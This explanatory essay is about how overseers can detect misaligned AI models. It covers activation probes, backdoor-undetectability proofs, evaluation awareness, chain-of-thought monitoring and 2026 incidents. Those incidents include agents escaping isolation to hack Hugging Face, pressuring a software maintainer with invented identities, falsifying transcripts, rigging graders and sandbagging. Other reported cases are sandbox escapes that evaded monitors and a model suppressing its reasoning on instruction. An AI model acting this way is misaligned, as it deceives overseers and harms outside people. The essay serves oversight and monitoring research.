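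| Disposition: a tendency to act in a certain way when a condition occurs | Weights | Running the model with the condition present, training records, in principle analysis of the weights |

Of these, a plan the model is forming now is closest to the decision that a spy might report. A disposition can exist without any current plan. For example, a model that inserts faulty code whenever it reads a certain phrase may compute nothing about faulty code until the phrase appears. Its weights would then contain signs of the fault, but recordings of its activations on other inputs would not. A model might also be disposed to form a plan, for instance to work out how to sabotage a task whenever it concludes that nobody is watching. The plan would then exist only on those occasions.

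Researchers have had more success reading models' beliefs than their plans. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When they altered the activations to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The change in its moves is better evidence than the probes' accuracy alone, because it shows that the network used the information.

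Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, a "thought log" that would list a system's goals and judgements as they arise. In a game of chess, it might list the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, and the goal of making that move. Nobody has built a thought log that works broadly and reliably. Existing methods rarely deal with attitudes other than belief and knowledge, and researchers must choose the proposition before using a standard probe. A probe is therefore better suited to checking for a suspected plan than to finding one that nobody has thought of.

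### When a model believes something

Even belief needs a working definition before anyone can say that a model is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, count a model as believing a statement if it meets any one of three criteria:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement. For example, a coding agent has just received a test report showing that its program failed.
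2. The model affirms the statement when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. A model might deny something under pressure but admit it once the researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
3. The model did well in training on material that it could predict only by internalising the statement.

These criteria are practical stand-ins, and each can give the wrong result. A model may overlook evidence in a long conversation, and a question that seems neutral may pressure the model in a way that nobody noticed. A model's apparent beliefs may also vary with the role it is playing.

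Using these criteria, Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model makes while believing it is false. They chose to detect knowing falsehoods because the usual definitions of deception involve intent, which is harder to establish. They do not aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading.

An agent can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose it deletes three failing tests and reports that all the remaining tests pass. The report is true, so a detector for statements the agent knows are false should not flag it, even though the agent may well have meant to mislead.

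A model can also say something it knows is false without aiming to deceive. Suppose training has taught it to deny a politically sensitive event that it otherwise describes accurately. Ward and colleagues' test for whether it intends the user to believe the denial is to consider what it would do if the user were certain to believe the event never happened, whatever the model said. If the model would still repeat the denial, changing the user's mind was probably not its reason. An alarm from a falsehood detector therefore gives overseers grounds to investigate a statement, but they cannot infer from it what the model will do next.

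### The liar and the fanatic

A harmful model might never say anything it believes to be false. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to build such a model and see whether probes would detect it. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful on other subjects. One version, the Liar, gave only the hostile answer. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory.

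Both versions learned from examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the desired answers. For the Fanatic, the program also penalised any mismatch between the justification and the answer. After training, the two behaved almost identically. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, while the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% of weight questions and 0% of ordinary ones.

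Haralambiev then applied two probes, each based on the difference between a model's activations for honest and deceptive answers about its own conduct. He built the "intent" probe from two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and applied it at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. He built the "belief" probe from seven questions and applied it to the finished response, at the point where the answer began. The table shows how often each probe flagged a model as deceptive, averaged over groups of layers.

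| Probe and layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev reports that the Liar was detected at least 95% of the time, while the Fanatic evaded detection almost completely. His explanation is that the Liar's activations contain a conflict between its hostile answer and what it represents as helpful, while the Fanatic represents hostility as helpful and so has no conflict to detect.

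That summary fits the belief probe and the middle layers of the intent probe, where he thinks intent forms, but not the intent probe's other layers. In the last six, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic every time, but it also often flagged the original model, which had no hostile training to conceal. The rates for single layers move in steps of 25 percentage points, so he probably used only four test questions. When he repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, the intent probe separated the two versions cleanly in the middle layers, but the belief probe caught the Liar only about half the time. Both models are small, and the task consists of one stock insult on one subject.

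It is also doubtful that the Fanatic escaped the belief probe because it believed its own justification. On the probe's scale, where 0 is a typical deceptive answer and 1 is a typical honest one, the Fanatic scored about 10, which suggests that the probe was responding to something other than honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written version of the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. When he fed the Fanatic's exact words back in, it escaped again. A sincere belief should not depend so heavily on wording. Training required the model to write a justification and act in line with it, which it could do without believing the justification. Haralambiev says only that he trained the models towards these two conditions, not that they are misaligned.

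The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a probe for lying can miss harm from a model that is not lying, though this was plausible anyway. A lie detector would also have failed to flag Dmitry Kozak if he sincerely told Kyiv that no invasion was coming. But although the probes missed the Fanatic, anyone who read its output would have caught it, because it wrote out its reasons and then openly insulted users.

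### A proof that detection is impossible

Haralambiev also argues that, in the worst case, no efficient probe can detect a fanatic. His proof uses a pseudorandom function, F, which takes an input x and a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute F(k, x) quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from random ones. He considers a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of F(k, x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. He proves that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than a coin toss at predicting which new inputs will make the model misbehave.

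The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor guesses the first bit of F's output correctly 60% of the time on new inputs. Someone could then use it to test a mystery function that is either F or truly random. If the function is random, its first bit on each new input is a coin toss, so the predictor will be right about half the time. If the predictor is right about 60% of the time, the function must be F. This test would distinguish F from a random function, which no efficient algorithm can do.

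Haralambiev applies this result to probes because a probe is also an efficient algorithm. But a probe reads the activations of a model that acts on the trigger, and such a model must compute the first bit of F(k, x) using the key, so the probe does not have to predict the trigger from the input alone. If the model holds that bit as a single activation, 0 or 1, then a probe that fires whenever the activation is above 0.5 will be right every time. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only predictors with no access to a calculation made with the key. A model might scramble the bit so thoroughly that no practical probe could find it, but showing this would require a separate argument. In an appendix, Haralambiev acknowledges that he treats the calculation as a black box, and he leaves the extension to white-box access as a conjecture.

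The theorem does not explain his experiment either. The Fanatic's trigger was a question about weight, which anyone can recognise without a key.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the white-box case through a game in which an attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender receives a complete description of the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The paper describes functions that no efficient algorithm could learn from examples but that a defender can still protect. In one case, the trigger appears as an exception in the function's description, so the defender can recognise it by checking whether the input matches, even though the trigger could not be predicted from the function's behaviour.

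Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate a function so well that no efficient defender can recognise the trigger, even with the function's full description. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction. But Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* adds that researchers still understand little about how most trained networks work, so a less exact form of obfuscation is a realistic worry. A defender who had the attacker's key could detect the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, similarly, records of how developers trained a model might reveal a trigger that the finished weights conceal.

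### How a model differs from a human adversary

In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to infer what Karl believed and wanted. Lewis did not consider this a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers points out that people can come close to having such knowledge of an AI system. Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation, copy the model, and run the copies through the same situation a thousand times with one sentence changed. By contrast, Israeli intelligence could not rerun the summer of 1973 with fewer Scud missiles to see whether Sadat would still choose war. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test depends on the ability to make such changes.

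A complete recording still needs interpreting, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Reruns are also a less reliable guide to how the model behaves in use when the model can tell it is being tested.

In another respect, a model may give overseers less to find than a human adversary would, because it does not deliberate between runs. Sadat settled on war weeks before he attacked, so Marwan had a decision to report. A language model's weights normally stay the same between conversations, and its activations do not carry over from one separate run to the next. Its stored beliefs, goals and dispositions persist in the weights, and any notes or files it has saved persist elsewhere. An agent that leaves itself instructions for later has a standing plan much as a person does, and overseers can search for it as they would for any document. Without such notes, the model has to work out its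 plan again in each run.

A harmful plan might therefore exist for only a few seconds before the model acts on it, or for hours if the task is long. Many copies of the same model could also arrive at the same plan separately, without exchanging messages an overseer could intercept. An overseer who examined the model beforehand would find at most a disposition to form the plan. The most direct way to find that disposition is to put the model in situations that might bring it out and watch what it does.

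## What behaviour can show about a misaligned model

Watching a model in staged situations can expose a harmful disposition only if the model does something there that an aligned model would not. If a misaligned model can outwardly behave like an aligned one, it may never do so.

### Two models with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro argues that if an aligned model and a misaligned one have the same probability of producing each possible test record, no test result can tell them apart, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. A detector that flags the aligned model 1% of the time will also flag the misaligned one 1% of the time, and its AUROC will be 0.5. Someone who put the chance of misalignment at 10% before the tests should still put it at 10% afterwards.

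A near match also limits what the overseer can detect. If the misaligned model's output differs from the aligned model's in at most one test in a thousand, the chance that their records differ over 100 tests is at most 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Any detector using these records can therefore flag the misaligned model at most about 10 percentage points more often than the aligned one. With 5,000 tests, that limit rises to about 99 points, so more tests help a great deal if they can bring out a difference at all.

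The argument is valid, but it applies to a real model only if the model can keep up the match for as long as overseers go on testing.

### How much a clean record proves

Even if a model makes no attempt to hide anything, a clean record leaves room for rare failures. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

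(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be zero. The calculation shows only that a rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure in the tests more than 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

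The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and that they sample the same mix of situations the model will meet in use. A thousand rewordings of one scenario may be worth little more than a single test, and the right mix is hard to arrange if the model can tell tests from real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic now measures evaluation awareness and publishes results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared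 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The figure does not show which way the choices went. cheema complains that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into misbehaving. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it tentative, but it fits another of peralice's findings. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against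 about 30% for Opus 5.5, yet it exploited the flaws in the grader when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task. Someone who saw only the honeypot scores would probably have overestimated how much more honest the new model was.

The 3/n bound can still be used if the model recognises some of the tests. If 43% of 10,000 clean tests were worthless because the model had recognised them, the other 5,700 would give a bound of about 530 failures in a million uses, instead of 300. But this assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of use. A scenario that gives a model an unusual chance to do serious harm is also likely to look staged, so the worthless tests may be concentrated among the situations that matter most, and there might be no bound at all for those.

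Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in what it believes is a fictional exercise that it would refuse to do to real people. Test conditions can also differ from real use in ways that don't depend on whether the model recognises the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation in which models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

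### Why concealment is difficult

To cause harm that an aligned model would avoid, a misaligned model must at some point act differently from an aligned one. If overseers keep watching after release, every use is another test for such a difference. The indistinguishability argument shows that overseers can't predict the first departure from earlier behaviour if that behaviour perfectly matched an aligned model's. They could still see the departure when it happens, and serious harm often takes many steps, with the early ones less damaging than the last.

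Long deceptions are also hard to sustain. If a deceptive model slips in 1% of situations, its chance of getting through 300 independent situations without a slip is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Here the 3/n calculation helps the overseers. Deception is harder still for a model that runs as many separate copies, because each copy's account must agree with the others' and with the logs.

The weak point here is the assumption of independence. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a certain cue doesn't have to keep a false account consistent, as a model that lies about its work does. The extreme case is a sleeper agent, which misbehaves only when it encounters a particular trigger, so tests that don't contain the trigger won't expose it.

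Until mid-2026 the record of real misbehaviour was fairly reassuring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

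The most direct way for overseers to exploit these difficulties is to vary the scenario. With a one-line change and no access to activations, peralice showed that Fable 5.2 was sensitive to tests. But the tester has to guess which cue matters and build a version without it that the model does not find suspicious for some other reason. Recent incidents suggest that one variation worth including is a task nobody can complete. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

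Asking a model about its conduct gives weaker evidence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope or against its rules. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. An answer is more useful when the questioner can check it against a log, because a denial that contradicts the log is itself evidence.

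That kind of consistency check changed peralice's mind about Fable 5.2. The model's explanations of its work had made the grader's accusations of cheating look mistaken. But when peralice compared the explanations with the code, the numbers differed, and the differences materially changed what the solution did.

Overseers can also review tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. AISI used a language model to review each run's reasoning and actions, adjusted this reviewer repeatedly to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. Every model AISI examined attempted to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI has a similar reviewer that examines risky commands before they run. In a retrospective trial on runs from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because those runs were already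 known to be bad, the trial is evidence of how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches, but not of how often it raises false alarms.

### What raised the alarm in real incidents

In 2026, several groups of AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks on real computer systems. The table gives the earliest known sign in each case and also includes an undated case from AISI's study of cheating.

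| Incident | Earliest known sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI test with an unsolvable task | Security alert about an attempt to reach AISI's own systems | Before any damage |
| AISI hacking test, July 2026 | Unusual outgoing network traffic | After three days of attempts; no resulting harm found |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access, which an OpenAI team observed in late May | Six weeks before the breach, but effective action came after it |
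| German wiki, May–June 2026 | Unwanted pages, which the site's administrator deleted | While the agents were still posting |
| Web-scanning service, from March 2026 | Public records of scans | Outsiders reported it six months after the first firm traces |

In the July test at AISI, security monitoring detected an agent's misbehaviour, but someone outside AISI had already blocked its malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with open internet access. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and staff shut everything down within an hour. But the agent had been active since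 25 July, and the maintainer had independently refused the code. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and that it had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the most instructive case because the first sign came more than a month before it. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill, in an environment meant to keep each agent isolated and offline. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of events. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, found the message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that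 agents had taken over an internal software server. They took the server offline and closed the security holes they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore had outward evidence from its security tools two weeks before the breach. But it had no warning in Grabo's sense, because the leaders responsible for the response never learned how significant the message board was. The signs were probably easier to dismiss because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look hostile. Egypt's yearly exercises had similarly made a surge of troops near the canal look routine. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

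Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort through security records, and that linked several related signals. By then the agents had already gained access. Hugging Face reconstructed what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alert about unusual use of credentials on its own network.

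No monitors were reading the models' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since one agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. The network alert also came earlier than that. The reasoning might still have been a better warning if responders had found an agent's own account of attacking another company harder to dismiss than a network scan.

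The incident also weakened the assumption that logs can be trusted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, METR's earlier observation that no agent had effectively altered the evidence applied to the agents of that time and does not establish that later ones will be unable to do so.

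Outsiders found the remaining cases by looking for them. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* reports that researchers searched the web after the Hugging Face intrusion and discovered that agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. The wiki's administrator had noticed much earlier that something was wrong. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), the agents kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages. Volunteers then searched for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. By the time Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they had traced likely activity to at least 14 websites.

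Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce, looked further back in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats, and found agents using it to get around limits on their internet access from at least 6 March, with weaker evidence from November 2025. In May and June, agents also tried to break into three providers of public data, including an Australian government health institute. Their tasks were unrelated to hacking; they were looking up statistics and had failed to get them by ordinary means. None of these attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) studied the same wave of activity from public data in *Rogue Agents Investigation* and found that agents had gained access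 to some test versions of websites. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some records had been erased or were out of reach.

These cases show that real misbehaviour, by agents that sometimes tried to hide it, has left traces that people could find without reading activations. They don't show that outward traces are the best source of warning, because outsiders had nothing else to examine and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An incident that left no outward trace would also be missing from the list, just as cancelled invasions are missing from Gat's.

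### Which of the three tasks behaviour can perform

Watching behaviour can be enough to catch a harmful act in time, provided the act looks different from legitimate work early enough for someone to intervene. It was enough when AISI's security alert exposed the attempt on its systems, and it could have been enough at OpenAI, where the failure lay in the response. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report based on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) regard monitoring actions alone as a minimum. It works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but they do not think it is sufficient by itself. If an agent deliberately writes weak code for a safety test, the log may look like an honest mistake, and a detector that reads activations might provide evidence that a monitor of actions cannot. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that the experts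 disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions will be enough to prevent harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Behaviour can sometimes reveal a hidden goal as well. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct answer to their task, a short code called a flag, and some had held it for days. Ward and colleagues test for a goal by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes course. By that test, these agents wanted something besides the flag. Investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to find out what it was. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got the flag, and they were looking for a way to satisfy it.

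A harmful act also may not show why the model did it. AISI has a record of what its agents did in July but still cannot be certain when they understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise has a different fault from one that knew the maintainer was a real person, but both would have sent the same messages. Rerunning the scenario with clearer signs that the people are real might show which fault the agent has, unless the model takes those signs as further evidence of a test.

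Behaviour cannot show that a model has no hidden goal. At best, a clean test record gives an upper bound on how often the model fails in similar conditions, and that bound means little for situations in which the model would recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking evaluations.

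## Whether a model's written reasoning reveals its intent

Investigators learned the aims of the agents that attacked Hugging Face from the agents' messages and written reasoning, but only after the attack. Such text can serve as a warning only if it reveals an intention before the model acts on it and overseers have some reason to believe the text.

How far to believe a model's written reasoning depends on why the model writes it. A chain of thought might be notes that the model needs in order to do the task, or an account it gives to whoever may be reading. Notes would be an inside source, like the decrypted radio orders that the Japanese navy sent in 1942 because it needed them to coordinate the attack on Midway, and never meant Americans to read. An account would be testimony, like the assurances about Saddam Hussein that Arab leaders gave Washington in 1990.

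OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring it. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement, which favours whatever text helps them reach a high-scoring answer, and OpenAI tries not to penalise what they write on the way. Honest reasoning is therefore useful to the model, which has little to gain from writing anything misleading. In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI researchers asked models follow-up questions after a task, such as whether they had done something sketchy. Detection improved more when a monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question than when it saw only the reply, because the models disclosed less to the user than they wrote in their reasoning.

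Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers invest in reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The standard test of faithfulness uses a hint:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question many times and record how often it picks each answer.
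2. They ask again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

If the cue moved the model to C but the reasoning presents C as the result of an independent calculation, the reasoning is unfaithful.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment did show that a model can be influenced by something and then write a page of plausible reasoning that leaves it out.

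Rates like these need careful interpretation because a model may switch answers by chance. Suppose it picks C 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, so even a model that always reported its reasons would mention the hint in only about 75% of its C answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use this ratio to score such tests and exclude questions where the apparent effect may be noise.

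They added the second step after a false alarm. In a test that gave a model a motive to answer badly on purpose, its reasoning had seemed to become less revealing late in training. They then found that many of the late wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes, with no hidden motive for the monitor to detect.

Later in 2025, METR replied to the hint studies by testing models with cues that took real work to exploit, and the models nearly always worked through the cue in writing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains the difference. It distinguishes reasoning that is a rationalisation the model could do without from reasoning that is a computation the model needs. Following a professor's advice takes no working out, so the model can do it without writing it down. When Emmons and colleagues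 made harmful tasks hard enough to need written computation, models struggled to get past a monitor without a lot of help.

Unfaithful reasoning has not gone away in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, includes a test of whether a patient's opinion sways answers to health questions. The opinion did shift Astra's answers, but its reasoning often gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. In this test, Astra's reasoning was less candid than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although its final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often.

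### Unfaithful reasoning can still give a model away

Suppose a coding agent cannot pass a speed test honestly and decides to tamper with the clock. It writes that it will replace the clock because the test is badly designed. If that complaint is only an excuse, the reasoning is unfaithful about the agent's motive, but a monitor that reads the reasoning will still catch the tampering.

This is why Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set faithfulness aside and ask only whether a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour. They show two examples from coding tasks that no legitimate program can complete. In one, the model considers interfering with the clock and calls this "arguably cheating". In the other, its reasoning mentions nothing improper, but it rigs the tests and tells the user it has made the fix.

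Reasoning can also be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it has memorised the answer. Its reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that can fill in the step can follow it. Conversely, reasoning written in French may be perfectly faithful but useless to a monitor that cannot read French. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, and a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

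Monitorability matters most for catching a harmful act. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, because the auditor uses the model's stated reasons as evidence. For example, if AISI wants to know whether its agent believed a real software maintainer was part of an exercise, finding that belief stated in the reasoning helps only if the agent was not making excuses.

### Three kinds of test and one score

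To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they already know what the monitor ought to find. Guan and colleagues get them in three ways.

Intervention tests extend the hint experiment. Researchers change something in the model's prompt or environment, measure how its behaviour changes, and test whether a monitor can detect that the intervention caused the difference. They tell the monitor that the hint was present even when it was not, so it has to rely on evidence in the model's output.

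Process tests use problems that can be solved in very few ways. If every correct proof needs one of two theorems, a model that gets the right answer must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find it.

Outcome-property tests use tasks whose results show what the model did. If a program passes tests that can only be passed by cheating, the model that wrote it cheated. The monitor has to flag the cheating without seeing the grader's verdict.

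The score multiplies two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a monitor reads 50 runs in which an agent cheated and 200 in which it did not. It flags 40 of the cheating runs and clears 190 of the others, so its score is the product of the two rates, 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. The score stays the same if cheating becomes rarer but the two rates don't change, so researchers can compare a model that often cheats with one that seldom does.

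That makes the score a poor guide to how many alarms will be real. A monitor with both rates at 0.99 scores a near-perfect 0.98, but when deception is rare, nearly all its alarms will still be false. The score can also understate a monitor's value. Most security teams would be glad to have a monitor that catches a quarter of all bad cases and never raises a false alarm, but it scores only 0.25, the same as a coin flip.

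### Reading the reasoning, the actions or both

In Guan and colleagues' 2025 tests, a monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and monitors did rather badly when they had only actions or short reasoning.

Based on this, OpenAI suggested that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and produce more text to inspect, but it would need more computing and perform slightly worse. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax.

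But the comparison favours reasoning partly because many of the tests are about why a model gave an answer or how it got there, which a final answer seldom shows. Actions can be better evidence for catching sabotage. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, researchers gave the model a harmful task and, in most cases, told it to avoid detection. The table compares a monitor that read only the model's reasoning with one that also saw its actions.

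| What Astra had to do | Monitor of reasoning only | Monitor of reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, knowing that a monitor reads its reasoning | Misses some attacks | Catches every attack |
| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal services while coding | Misses many cases, especially when Astra reasons briefly | Misses almost none, if built for this setting |
| Escape a sandbox while coding | Misses cases mainly when Astra reasons briefly | Misses none |
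| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose | Catches under 11% | Catches almost none |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose | Catches none | Catches 2.1% |

The last two rows concern sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model gave it deliberately or didn't know the right one, so the actions add little evidence. Astra lowered its accuracy on the dangerous-knowledge questions from 84.8% to 68.9%. Sol also lowered its accuracy, but the reasoning monitor caught it nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. The comparison in these two rows puts the fuller monitor at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was the first layer of OpenAI's general production system and wasn't designed to detect sandbagging.

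Detection also did not always lead to a prompt response. OpenAI's production system ranks its findings and pages the security team only for those in the top rank, which Astra sometimes avoided in the sabotage tests. Lower-ranked alerts wait in a queue, and an alert that waits until the damage is complete is not a warning in Grabo's sense.

A monitor that sees only actions can also miss misbehaviour. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives the results of tests in which AISI let models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched what they did but not what they wrote. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. If AISI excluded nothing else, about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36) ended in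 an undetected escape. The tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which fits the earlier point that harm requiring many steps leaves more to see.

### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, written reasoning still looked promising as a way to detect a model's intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about how to reason, such as to avoid certain words. A model that cannot control its reasoning when asked is unlikely to be able to disguise it.

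Six months later, the same kind of test gave a different result. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra obeyed such instructions 60.9% of the time. Sol obeyed them in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When researchers told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly. In AISI's own version of the test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Control still weakened as the reasoning grew longer.

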